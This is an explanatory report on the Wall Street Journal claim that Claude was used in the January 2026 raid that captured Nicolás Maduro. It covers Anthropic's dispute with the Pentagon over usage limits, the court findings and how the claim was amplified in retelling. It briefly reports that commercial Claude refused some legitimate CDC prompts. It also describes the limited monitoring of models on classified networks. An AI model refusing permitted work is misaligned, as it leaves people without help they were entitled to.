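# The Wall Street Journal report that Claude was used in the capture of Nicolás Maduro

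## The raid on Caracas and how Claude came to be on military networks

On 13 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Journal's unnamed sources said the military had access to Claude through Palantir, a data company whose software the Pentagon uses widely. To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper, carried the story in full. The story mattered because Anthropic's terms limit how the military may use Claude, the two sides were already arguing over those limits, and two weeks later the government ordered all its agencies to stop using the company's products.

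Reuters could not verify the story on the day. Axios, in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), had two sources of its own for the same claim, and a senior administration official told the outlet that the Pentagon would re-evaluate its partnership with Anthropic. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. Since September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War, and court papers use that name.)

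### The raid of 3 January 2026

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the operation, code-named Absolute Resolve, to reporters later the same morning. In the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the press conference, Caine calls it an "apprehension mission" that the military carried out at the request of the Department of Justice. The aim was to seize Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and bring them to trial on the drug-trafficking charges for which federal prosecutors in New York had indicted them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the same reporters that the operation was at its core an arrest of two fugitives, supported by the military.

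President Trump ordered the raid at 10:46 p.m. Eastern time on 2 January. More than 150 aircraft, including bombers, fighters, surveillance planes and drones, took off from 20 bases on land and at sea. The helicopters carrying the extraction force flew in about 100 feet above the water. US Space Command and Cyber Command helped clear their path. Caine did not specify how, though Trump said that the lights of Caracas were largely off "due to a certain expertise that we have". As the helicopters neared the city, US aircraft attacked Venezuela's air defences. The Journal reported that several sites in Caracas were bombed.

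The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. Caracas time. They came under fire and returned it, and one was hit but kept flying. Maduro and Flores surrendered, and by 4:29 a.m. the force was back over the sea with both of them on board. The helicopters took the couple to a warship, the USS Iwo Jima. That same Saturday, a Justice Department plane carrying Maduro landed at Stewart Air National Guard Base in Newburgh, New York, as The Boston Globe reported in *Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro arrived in New York after capture* (2026). Two days later he pleaded not guilty in a Manhattan court.

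Delta Force, the army's elite raiding unit, led the assault, together with the 75th Ranger Regiment and the aviation regiment that flies special-operations helicopters. Scripps News reported that nearly 200 US personnel took part. That figure presumably covers only the people who went in, since it seems too small to include the crews of 150 aircraft.

Estimates of the number killed range from 67 to 83, excluding an early Venezuelan figure of 100 that Venezuela itself revised. The interior minister gave that figure on 7 January. Nine days later the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, lowered it to 83, according to AFP's *US strike against Maduro killed 47 Venezuelan soldiers* (2026). The 83 included 47 Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cubans, some of whom had been guarding Maduro, leaving four others. He said more than 112 people were injured. American officials had meanwhile estimated about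 75 dead, including civilians. One official said at least 67 and another said 75 to 80, according to the Daily Herald's *Maduro raid killed about 75 in Venezuela, US officials assess*.

The Cuban number is the firmest of these, since Cuba announced it separately and received 32 bodies on 15 January, as Reuters reported in *Forty-seven Venezuelan soldiers killed in US attack, minister says* (2026). But the White House aide Stephen Miller said US officials thought Cuba was undercounting. The number of civilian deaths is the least clear. AFP noted in mid-January that Venezuela had yet to give a full breakdown. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, lists one woman by name, Yohana Rodríguez Sierra, 45, and an injured relative, 22.

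No Americans died. Gunshots and shrapnel injured seven US service members, five of whom were back on duty within three days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Caine gave much of the credit to intelligence work. Over several months, he said, agencies including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite imagery had learned how Maduro moved, where he lived, what he ate and wore, and what pets he kept. He did not mention AI, so any evidence of Claude's role in the raid has to come from outside the official account.

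### What Claude is

Claude is a large language model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described such models as algorithmic systems that developers train on massive datasets to find patterns and associations in language. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model generates a reply. For example, an intelligence analyst could give it a few hundred pages of reports in Spanish and ask for an English summary or every mention of a certain building.

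Claude can also act as an agent if its users connect it to other software. It can then look things up, take actions online and work through a long task without step-by-step direction. So the statement that the military "used Claude" could mean anything from summarising a document to something much closer to the operation itself.

The court also noted that all such models sometimes produce answers that depart from what their makers intended or repeat mistaken judgments in the training data, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in Washington, says that Claude can be inaccurate and unpredictable, and that people can misuse it. The company gives this as its reason for having a usage policy, the contract terms that list what a customer may not do with the model.

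### Through a contractor's door

Anthropic began working for the US government well before the dispute, mostly through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir put the model inside its AI Platform, a product that lets customers run AI models on their own data. It hosted the model in a computing environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which allows it to hold information classified up to "secret". Few companies have that accreditation, which helps explain why Anthropic went through a contractor. In the announcement, the companies said Claude would process large amounts of data, spot trends, review documents and help officials decide quickly in urgent situations, while leaving the decisions to them.

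The California court later wrote that intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In an April 2026 order, a federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon began that year to use Claude "in connection with various military operations", which it did not name. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quoted the order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). If the appeals court is right, any role Claude had in the Caracas raid would not have been its first in a military operation.

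In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes only for national security customers. It also got these models through partners' platforms. Anthropic announced them that June and said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had them. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top-secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

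Claude Gov differs from the public product mainly in that it refuses less often to work with classified material. Anthropic also said that it interprets intelligence and defence documents and cybersecurity data better, and handles more of the languages and dialects that matter to the agencies. Seven months before the raid, the company suggested using it for strategic planning, intelligence analysis, threat assessment and "operational support", which is a broad phrase.

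Over the same period, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest cloud-security approvals for data that is sensitive but not classified. Anthropic's usage policy at the time already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the parties later fought over these two restrictions. The California court found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk before the dispute.

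The contract that most news stories mention came in July 2025. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon could spend, not the amount it had paid. The work was to build trial systems, some of them adapted to the Pentagon's own data, and to study how adversaries might use AI. The Journal's sources said Claude reached the raid by a different route, Anthropic's older partnership with Palantir. In its July announcement, Anthropic said Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. In August 2025, Anthropic added an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

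By early 2026, Claude was well established in the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He was fighting with the Pentagon when he wrote this, but the Journal had reported much the same as fact two weeks earlier. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and modelling and simulation among the uses. Other defence contractors sell the government products with Claude built in, so an officer may well be using Claude inside software that carries another company's name.

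### How a model runs on a classified network

People who use Claude at home or at work reach it over the internet, on a service that Anthropic operates. The company can watch for harmful activity there as it happens and sometimes step in. The military arrangement works differently, as the California court explained in its order of 27 August 2026.

Anthropic's role in the deployment is to train a model and hand it over to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model before anyone may use it in operations. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with baselines and with what humans would say. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. If the model passes, it goes into use, and Anthropic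 cannot see what anyone asks it.

Anthropic also cannot change the copy of Claude on the classified network. A trained model is in effect a very large file of numbers, and that file stays as it was on the day of delivery. Makers of ordinary software can send out updates, but Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the new one has to go through the testing again. The court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is in place.

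Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's answer. The usage policy is only a contract, and nothing in the software would alert Anthropic if a military user broke it.

Anthropic can shape the model's behaviour before the handover, as it concedes in its brief in the Washington case. This gives it real influence, because the model continues to refuse whatever training has taught it to refuse. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. But such refusals result from past training and do not require anyone at Anthropic to monitor the model, which the company could not do on a classified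 network.

Much of this account comes from sworn statements by Anthropic, which had every reason to play down its own control. The Pentagon had the opposite incentive, and in March 2026 it argued that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The court found no explanation in the government's record of how Anthropic could do this, and noted that the government had since backed away from the claim. The technical description is therefore a good deal stronger than one company's word. The California order does not settle whether the government could blacklist the company, because the Washington appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in the parallel case on 25 September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

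Anthropic therefore had no log to consult and no other way to check for itself whether Claude had been used in the Caracas raid. It could find out only from someone who knew about the operation. The senior official who spoke to Axios on 13 February said that Anthropic did ask, and that the question "caused real concerns" across the Pentagon.

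## The contract dispute that was already under way, autumn 2025 to 12 February 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing for months over what the military could do with Claude before anyone asked about its part in the raid. The argument grew out of talks that began in autumn 2025 about giving many more people access to Claude through GenAI.mil. This Pentagon portal for commercial AI models is meant to serve the department's three million civilian and military staff.

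During those talks, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted a clause instead that let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge noted in the court's March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the demand covered every version of Claude.

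Anthropic gave up most of its limits. The military's version of the usage policy was already looser than the public one, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both restrictions were already in force, so the Pentagon was the side seeking to change the terms, at least on these two points.

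Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is under secretary for research and engineering, was the official who wanted the change. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," he told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, in March 2026, after the talks had collapsed. He said one of the forbidden uses was planning kinetic strikes, which are attacks with physical weapons such as bombs and missiles. He set out to renegotiate with every company that supplied the Pentagon with AI models.

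Michael blamed the terms on Biden administration officials, who he said were "asleep at the wheel". That is only partly fair. The partnership with Palantir dates from the Biden years, but Claude Gov and the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic both came under President Trump.

### The reasons on each side

Some of Anthropic's reasons concerned Claude's limitations. Amodei told Michael by email that, judging by the company's training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. It could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could have grave consequences. If the military used it for mass surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user had intended and accidentally break civil liberties law.

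Amodei also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote today's laws. For example, the government can buy more commercial data about people than officials could ever read, but a model could transcribe and combine it to show the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. In remarks quoted by Salon (2026), Amodei described software that listens to public conversations, picks out members of the opposition and makes "a map of all 100 million". If the law permits such surveillance, a promise to use Claude only lawfully does not prevent it.

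Amodei also told interviewers that constitutional protections depend partly on soldiers who would disobey an illegal order. A fully autonomous weapon would not necessarily provide that check. This objection is separate from the one about reliability, because a better model would not resolve it and improvements in the weapons may even strengthen it.

The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Officials compared AI to any other technology or weapon, according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. The military already had to obey the law, and Michael also pointed to the department's own restrictions, policies and safety tests.

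He also objected that Anthropic's approach required him to think of every future situation that might need an exception, which he told Pirate Wires he could not do "for a three-million-person department". "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," another Pentagon official told Semafor.

Michael called the two restrictions "red herrings". On surveillance, he said that the Pentagon was not the FBI and that spying on Americans was not its business. He also found the complaint odd coming from an AI company, since such companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves. He did not rule out weapons in the same way. He wanted AI for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield partly based in space, because a person could not identify and hit a very fast missile in time. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in late February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous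 weapons. Parnell presumably did not mean missile defence, but his statement is hard to reconcile with Michael's as worded.

### The missile question and the meeting of 4 December

Michael says he spent much of the negotiation putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and an AI system could shoot them down with a laser. Anthropic agreed to an exception for that. In another, missiles are approaching at hypersonic speed and the military has 90 seconds to act. According to Michael, Anthropic's side said this might also be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens and you need an ...".

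In a court declaration of 24 March 2026, Michael said the conversation took place at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them "in real time" to seek permission for an exception to one of their limits. In his earlier memorandum of 2 March, which gave the Pentagon's reasons for blacklisting the company, he had described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". That is a much broader claim than his declaration supports.

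The press reported the exchange before it came up in court. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported on 24 February that Michael had asked the question in early December and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Albergotti attributed the account of the answer to people familiar with the administration. Three days later, a Washington Post story, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), gave a slightly different version, in which the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. A defence official summarised Amodei's reply as saying that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out.

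These accounts probably describe the same meeting. Michael's declaration matches Semafor's date, so the Post's source may have had the date wrong by a month, though Michael could have asked the question twice. Every version of the reply comes from the government's side.

Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman told Semafor that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his account, but he did not name them.

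The two sides disagree about less than it first appears. Michael himself remembers Anthropic being open to an exception, and he told Pirate Wires that the company accepted the need for automation in Golden Dome. They dispute whether the exception would have been in the contract beforehand or whether someone would have had to call Anthropic with a missile in the air. Somebody may have spoken loosely in the meeting, and Anthropic's written offers may have been more generous. Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language between 4 December and 4 March, and those drafts are better evidence of what Anthropic was asking for than anyone's memory of a conversation. Anthropic says it proposed wording that expressly gave up any say in how the government conducts its missions.

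### Hegseth turns the demand into policy

The talks then stalled for several weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill in December. Michael wrote to him on 14 January to resume the talks, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story about emails that emerged in the litigation. By then Michael's boss had made the Pentagon's position much harder to negotiate.

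On 9 January, six days after the raid, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders the six-page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, or until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. He did not mention Anthropic or Venezuela.

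The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for such a clause since the autumn, so the idea cannot have come from the raid. The memorandum extended the demand to every supplier and set a deadline. It also made it harder for Michael to compromise, since any special terms for Anthropic would now be an exception to the secretary's written order.

Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of making a model behave as people intend. According to Albergotti, this worried some people at Anthropic, who feared that the military would trust the models too much, too early, and make deadly mistakes.

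Hegseth also told Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute. This weakens Michael's argument that the department's internal policies and tests made Anthropic's limits unnecessary, because his board could waive at least some of them. A company that signed an "any lawful use" clause would be relying mostly on the law to limit how the department used its technology.

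Hegseth repeated the message on 12 January in a speech at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in South Texas. He announced that Grok, the model made by Musk's AI company xAI, would join GenAI.mil, which had opened in December with a version of Google's Gemini. "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," he said, as Gizmodo reported. He did not name a company, but a person familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that he meant Anthropic.

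### An email, an essay and the first leaks

Amodei's reply to Michael on 15 January was conciliatory. He explained the proposed limits in detail and said they came "with tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise. He wrote that Anthropic knew how its own models behaved and where they failed, and that it was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. During the negotiations he also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

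Later that month Amodei published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", about the dangers of advanced AI. By 26 January, Frazier (2026) was discussing it on the website Lawfare in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He wrote that AI should support national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

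The email and the essay are compatible, but they raise different concerns. The email gave Michael an engineer's account of what Claude could not do reliably, while the public essay warned about what governments might do with models that worked very well. Anyone at the Pentagon who suspected that engineering was not the only reason for the restrictions was right, and Amodei had never hidden that.

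The dispute reached the newspapers in the last days of January. Reuters' *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use sources say* cited six people who said the talks were at a standstill. Some of them said the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's help even if it won the argument. Anthropic trains its models to avoid steps that might lead to harm, they said, and its staff would have to retool them. Anthropic said only that it was in "productive discussions" about continuing its work.

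On 29 January the Wall Street Journal ran a story by Keach Hagey under a headline saying that the clash put the $200 million contract at risk. The Law in Action blog post *When Artificial Intelligence Goes to War* reproduces part of the story. Hagey reported that Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance also limited what law-enforcement agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the FBI could do with Claude. The story appeared two weeks before the Journal's report on the raid.

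Michael believes that Anthropic leaked the negotiations to attract researchers from its rival OpenAI and to win over customers who dislike Trump. He found it suspicious that the stories focused on the two most frightening topics the sides had discussed. The Reuters story cited unnamed people and doesn't show which side they were on. Michael and Amodei both complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press, and Amodei objected to public remarks by "senior administration officials".

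Accounts of the mood also differ. Michael told Pirate Wires that the talks were "three months of knockdown, drag-out negotiations". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore in a court declaration that they "remained cordial and amicable" throughout. Michael did not dispute this in his own declarations.

Politics made an agreement harder. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. The company had opposed a White House effort to override state AI laws. In January Amodei said the administration's policy of allowing American AI chip exports to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, told the Post that the clash was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". He may be right, but the two sides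 would have had to settle their disagreement over the clause even if they had been on good terms.

In early February Michael told reporters that an AI company could not sell its product to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things". On 11 February Reuters reported that the Pentagon was pressing several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to offer their tools on classified networks without many of their usual restrictions. Méndez and Babu mentioned that report in the agency's 13 February story about the raid. On 12 February Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in an interview with the New York Times.

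### What OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted

Anthropic's three main competitors had been more accommodating, though all four companies had agreed to military work. The three competitors had signed prototype contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents about the four companies' deals, which Biddle obtained for The Intercept through a lawsuit. The tools were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

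They differed over conditions. By mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to remove their safeguards for use on the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A few days earlier Axios had reported more cautiously that military users could reach the three companies' models without many of the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Unclassified systems mostly handle administration, so the companies had made their concessions where their models were least likely to be involved in using weapons.

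The Pentagon also wanted its "all lawful purposes" standard to apply to classified work. The Decoder (2026) reported that, according to an official, one of the three companies had already agreed to this and the other two were showing "more flexibility than Anthropic". The company that had agreed was probably xAI, since officials said later in February that it had signed a deal for classified systems, but it is uncertain whether it had signed by the 12th.

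Most of this comes from government officials, who had good reason to make Anthropic look isolated, and the three companies did not respond when the Post asked them. Still, nobody has suggested that any of them was resisting as Anthropic was. Claude was still the only model running on the classified networks. A senior administration official conceded to Axios that the competitors were "just behind" in specialised government work, which would make it hard to replace Claude quickly.

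## What the Journal and other outlets reported, and how well it is supported

The Journal's story of 13 February made one important new claim, that the US military had used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro. The paper attributed this to "people familiar with the matter". It did not say how many people there were, how they knew, or whether they worked for the Pentagon, Palantir, Anthropic or someone else.

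The same people said that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. It was already public that Palantir had offered Claude on secret networks for more than a year, and that no other company's model was yet running on classified systems. If the people who planned or ran the raid used a large language model on those systems, it was almost certainly Claude. But they could have managed without one, so these facts make the report more plausible without proving it.

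Much of the rest of the story, which To Vima reprinted, concerns Anthropic's contract, its quarrels with the Trump administration and the AI companies' need to justify their valuations. The Journal did not report what Claude did in the operation, who used it or whether it made any difference. Its statement that AI tools can do "everything from summarizing documents to controlling autonomous drones" was about the technology in general and hardly narrows down what happened in Caracas.

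The Journal also wrote that the military might have used other AI tools for unclassified tasks. Google's Gemini is one candidate, because it had been on GenAI.mil since December.

### What Axios added

Axios published its own report the same day, citing two sources it described as having knowledge of the situation. They also said the military had used Claude in the raid, including during the active operation and not only in the preparations.

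Many of the people working on the operation that night were presumably far from Caracas. Staff at headquarters must have been reading incoming reports and briefing commanders for hours. Claude would have been used during the operation if an officer asked it to condense a batch of those reports, or if an officer used it to choose where a helicopter should land, which would be far more consequential. Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role. It noted that the military had previously used the model to analyse satellite imagery or intelligence, which suggests the kind of work the military trusted it with.

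Axios also could not establish whether the use involved Palantir. If both outlets had spoken to exactly the same people, Axios would presumably have heard about Palantir too, so the two reports probably had at least partly different sources. That makes them stronger evidence together than one report that another outlet repeated, although the sources could have learned of Claude's use from the same colleague.

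The sources' motives are just as hard to judge. The report appeared during a contract dispute in which each side was unhappy about what the other was telling the press. An official might have talked about the raid to make Anthropic look unreliable, or someone might have done so to show that the military depended on Claude, but neither motive would make the claim false.

Later that day Axios changed its headline and text after the senior administration official commented. The official complained that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and said this suggested that "they might not approve if it was". Anthropic disputed this account. The official's complaint does not confirm the story, because the official said "if it was" and Axios did not quote the official as saying that the military had used Claude.

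### What the companies and the government said

Anthropic gave the same statement to the Journal, Axios and Fox News. A spokesperson said the company "cannot comment on whether Claude, or any other AI model, was used" in any specific operation, classified or otherwise. The spokesperson added that every use of Claude, in business or government, must comply with Anthropic's usage policies, and that the company works closely with its partners to ensure this.

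The statement neither confirms nor denies the report. A company with classified customers would probably have to give this answer whether or not the story was true. The spokesperson also described what the policies require of customers, but did not say whether the reported use complied with them.

The Pentagon declined to comment to both the Journal and Fox News, and Palantir did not immediately respond to the Journal. Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) was published that same Friday. Reuters got no immediate response from the Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic or Palantir and could not immediately verify the story. Its inability to do so is only weak evidence against the Journal's report, since few news agencies could check a claim about a classified operation within hours.

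Anonymous sources went further than the spokesperson. One told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had followed the company's usage policy in all cases. Another made a stronger claim in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026), saying that Anthropic had visibility into both classified and unclassified use of its model and was confident that all of it complied with the policy.

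That conflicts with an undisputed finding by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the company "does not have direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses the model. The finding outweighs a remark from an unnamed source. The person who spoke to Fox News may have meant information that partners pass on to Anthropic, or may have been wrong. Either way, the company's confidence must have rested largely on trust in its partners and customers, so it is poor evidence of what they did with Claude on the night of the raid.

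### What a language model could do in such a raid

Neither the Journal nor Axios identified Claude's task, so one can only infer what a language model might usefully have done. The most opportunities to use one came during the months of preparation. Caine said that intelligence agencies had studied Maduro's movements, homes and habits. Such work produces a lot of text, in this case presumably much of it in Spanish. It might include transcripts of intercepted calls, informants' reports and specialists' notes on satellite images.

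An analyst could use a model to get through this material faster. Software searches a store of documents and gives the model the relevant ones and the analyst's question. The model then writes an answer, which the analyst can check against the originals. For example, it could translate an intercepted call or identify a conflict between two reports about where Maduro slept on a particular night.

Agencies were already using Claude for some of these jobs. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026), an article on the news site CubaHeadlines, reports that court papers in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon mention summarising threat assessments and translating intercepted material. But the court papers describe national security work in general and do not tie either task to Caracas.

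Axios's mention of satellite imagery is also ambiguous. The model might have examined the pictures themselves, or it might have read and compared what human specialists had written about them, which is much closer to ordinary document work.

Claude could have helped with planning too. A planner might ask it which later steps in a draft plan depend on a helicopter arriving on time, or ask it to compare several timetables. On the night of the operation, it could have translated Venezuelan radio traffic or summarized incoming messages for a commander with little time to read. Speed would be the main attraction in all these cases, though it would bring the main danger, a plausible mistake that nobody had time to catch, such as a wrong street name in a translation.

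David Alandete, a White House correspondent whose comments Martinez reported, suggested that Claude might also have helped analyse surveillance information and track people or vehicles.

Claude is less likely to have been used to operate weapons. To explain how powerful the technology is, the Washington appeals court noted in its September 2026 opinion (archived by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) that someone could deploy Claude in a way that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike. Neither the Journal nor Axios reported that Claude did anything like this in Caracas, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the model was not reliable enough for such work. Office tasks are a much safer guess, if only because the military already used Claude for them.

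### How the claim grew in the retelling

Other outlets soon made the story sound firmer than it was. Fox News said in its headline that Claude helped capture Maduro, though it credited a report and its article stayed close to the Journal's wording. Christou (2026) wrote in the Guardian article *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* that the Journal had "revealed" the use of Claude, which implies that the claim was established. The word "allegedly" in that title came from a human rights group that catalogued the article, while The Guardian's own headline ended with "report says".

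The largest addition came on 17 February, from the military affairs site Small Wars Journal. Its *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) said that "AI-enabled targeting" had reportedly played a part in the bombing of Caracas. It presented this as a summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, but that story contains no such claim. The story said that the mission included bombing several sites, and in the next sentence that Anthropic's guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence. Someone reading quickly could connect the two sentences and conclude that Claude had helped with the bombing.

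This is a serious mistake because it connects Claude directly to attacks that may have killed people. An analyst who used the model to translate a phone call would have played a very different part from one who used it to choose a building to bomb, and the original report doesn't support either version.

Two days later, *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credited Axios with reporting that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use to help "plan and execute" the operation. This is closer to what Axios had published on 13 February, since its sources said Claude was used during the operation and "not just in preparations for it". But "plan and execute" describes specific kinds of work, and Axios had written that it could not confirm Claude's role. The news site SAN kept that uncertainty, reporting in *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in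 Maduro raid as contract faces review* that it was not clear exactly how the military had used Claude.

These articles relied on the Journal, Axios or both for the claim that the military used Claude, and did not independently confirm it. AFP was still attributing the claim to those two outlets on 19 May, in a story carried by Space War. Three months after the first reports, it had evidently found no firmer source.

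### What the court papers add

Anthropic went to court in March 2026, and the papers in its two cases contain a different kind of evidence, including signed statements by named officials. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in the Pentagon's warfighting systems "during a time of active military operations". In a declaration of 17 March, he explained that he was referring to a comment an Anthropic executive made to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational support software. According to the California court, the declaration did not name the executive. The court did not identify the supplier or the operation.

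The California court also found it undisputed that, before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation. Both sides therefore seem to have accepted that the military had used Claude in some operation. This is better evidence than either news report because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

It is harder to show that the operation was the Caracas raid. The episode closely resembles the one the senior official described to Axios in February, when the official said Anthropic had asked about the raid. They are probably the same episode, and if so, Michael's signed statements indirectly support the Journal's story. But the court did not connect the two accounts, so readers have to infer the link.

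The Washington appeals court's 25 September ruling was no more explicit. Its opinion begins by referring to a dispute over the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the opinion mentions Palantir and the capture of Maduro only later, when describing media reports that Anthropic had put into the record.

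Alandete nevertheless wrote on X that the ruling confirmed Claude's involvement, and Martinez's article appeared under a headline giving AI a "key role" in Maduro's capture. But Martinez also wrote that the court had not specifically identified the operation and that what the technology did had not been disclosed.

Citing the court's opinion as proof of the claim is partly circular, because it means relying on the same newspaper reports. Reporters published the claim in February, Anthropic filed some of the coverage with the court, and the judges mentioned it in their opinion.

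According to Martinez, the court also mentions a possibility, which it attributes to Anthropic, that the episode concerned a "kinetic operation" to capture a foreign head of state. That most likely refers to the Caracas raid. If Anthropic did suggest this, it would be stronger evidence than a press report, because one of the company's executives had been in the conversation. However, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have been repeating or interpreting what someone else had told it.

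The word "ongoing" is another difficulty. Only about two and a half hours passed between the helicopters' arrival at Maduro's compound and the force's return over the sea. The official quoted by Axios described a question about whether the military had used Claude in the raid, which suggests the raid was already over. The court may have used the word loosely, or it may have meant a longer campaign that included the raid. Michael's phrase "a time of active military operations" is vague enough to fit either reading.

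The main claims stood as follows in December 2026.

| Claim | Source | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| The military used Claude in the raid | Unnamed people who spoke to the Journal, as carried by To Vima, and two sources who spoke to Axios | Probable. Court papers support its use in an operation abroad, but neither court identified that operation as the raid. |
| The military had access to Claude through Palantir | The Journal's sources | Likely. Axios could not establish the link to the raid. |
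| The military used Claude during the raid as well as before it | The two sources who spoke to Axios | Possible, but the precise role is unconfirmed. |
| Claude helped with bombing targets | Small Wars Journal | Unsupported. The Journal's story contains no such claim. |
| Anthropic could see how the military used Claude | An unnamed source who spoke to Fox News | Contradicted by the California court's finding that it had no direct visibility. |
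| The September ruling confirmed Claude's role in the raid | Alandete, as reported by Martinez | Incorrect. The court did not identify the operation. |

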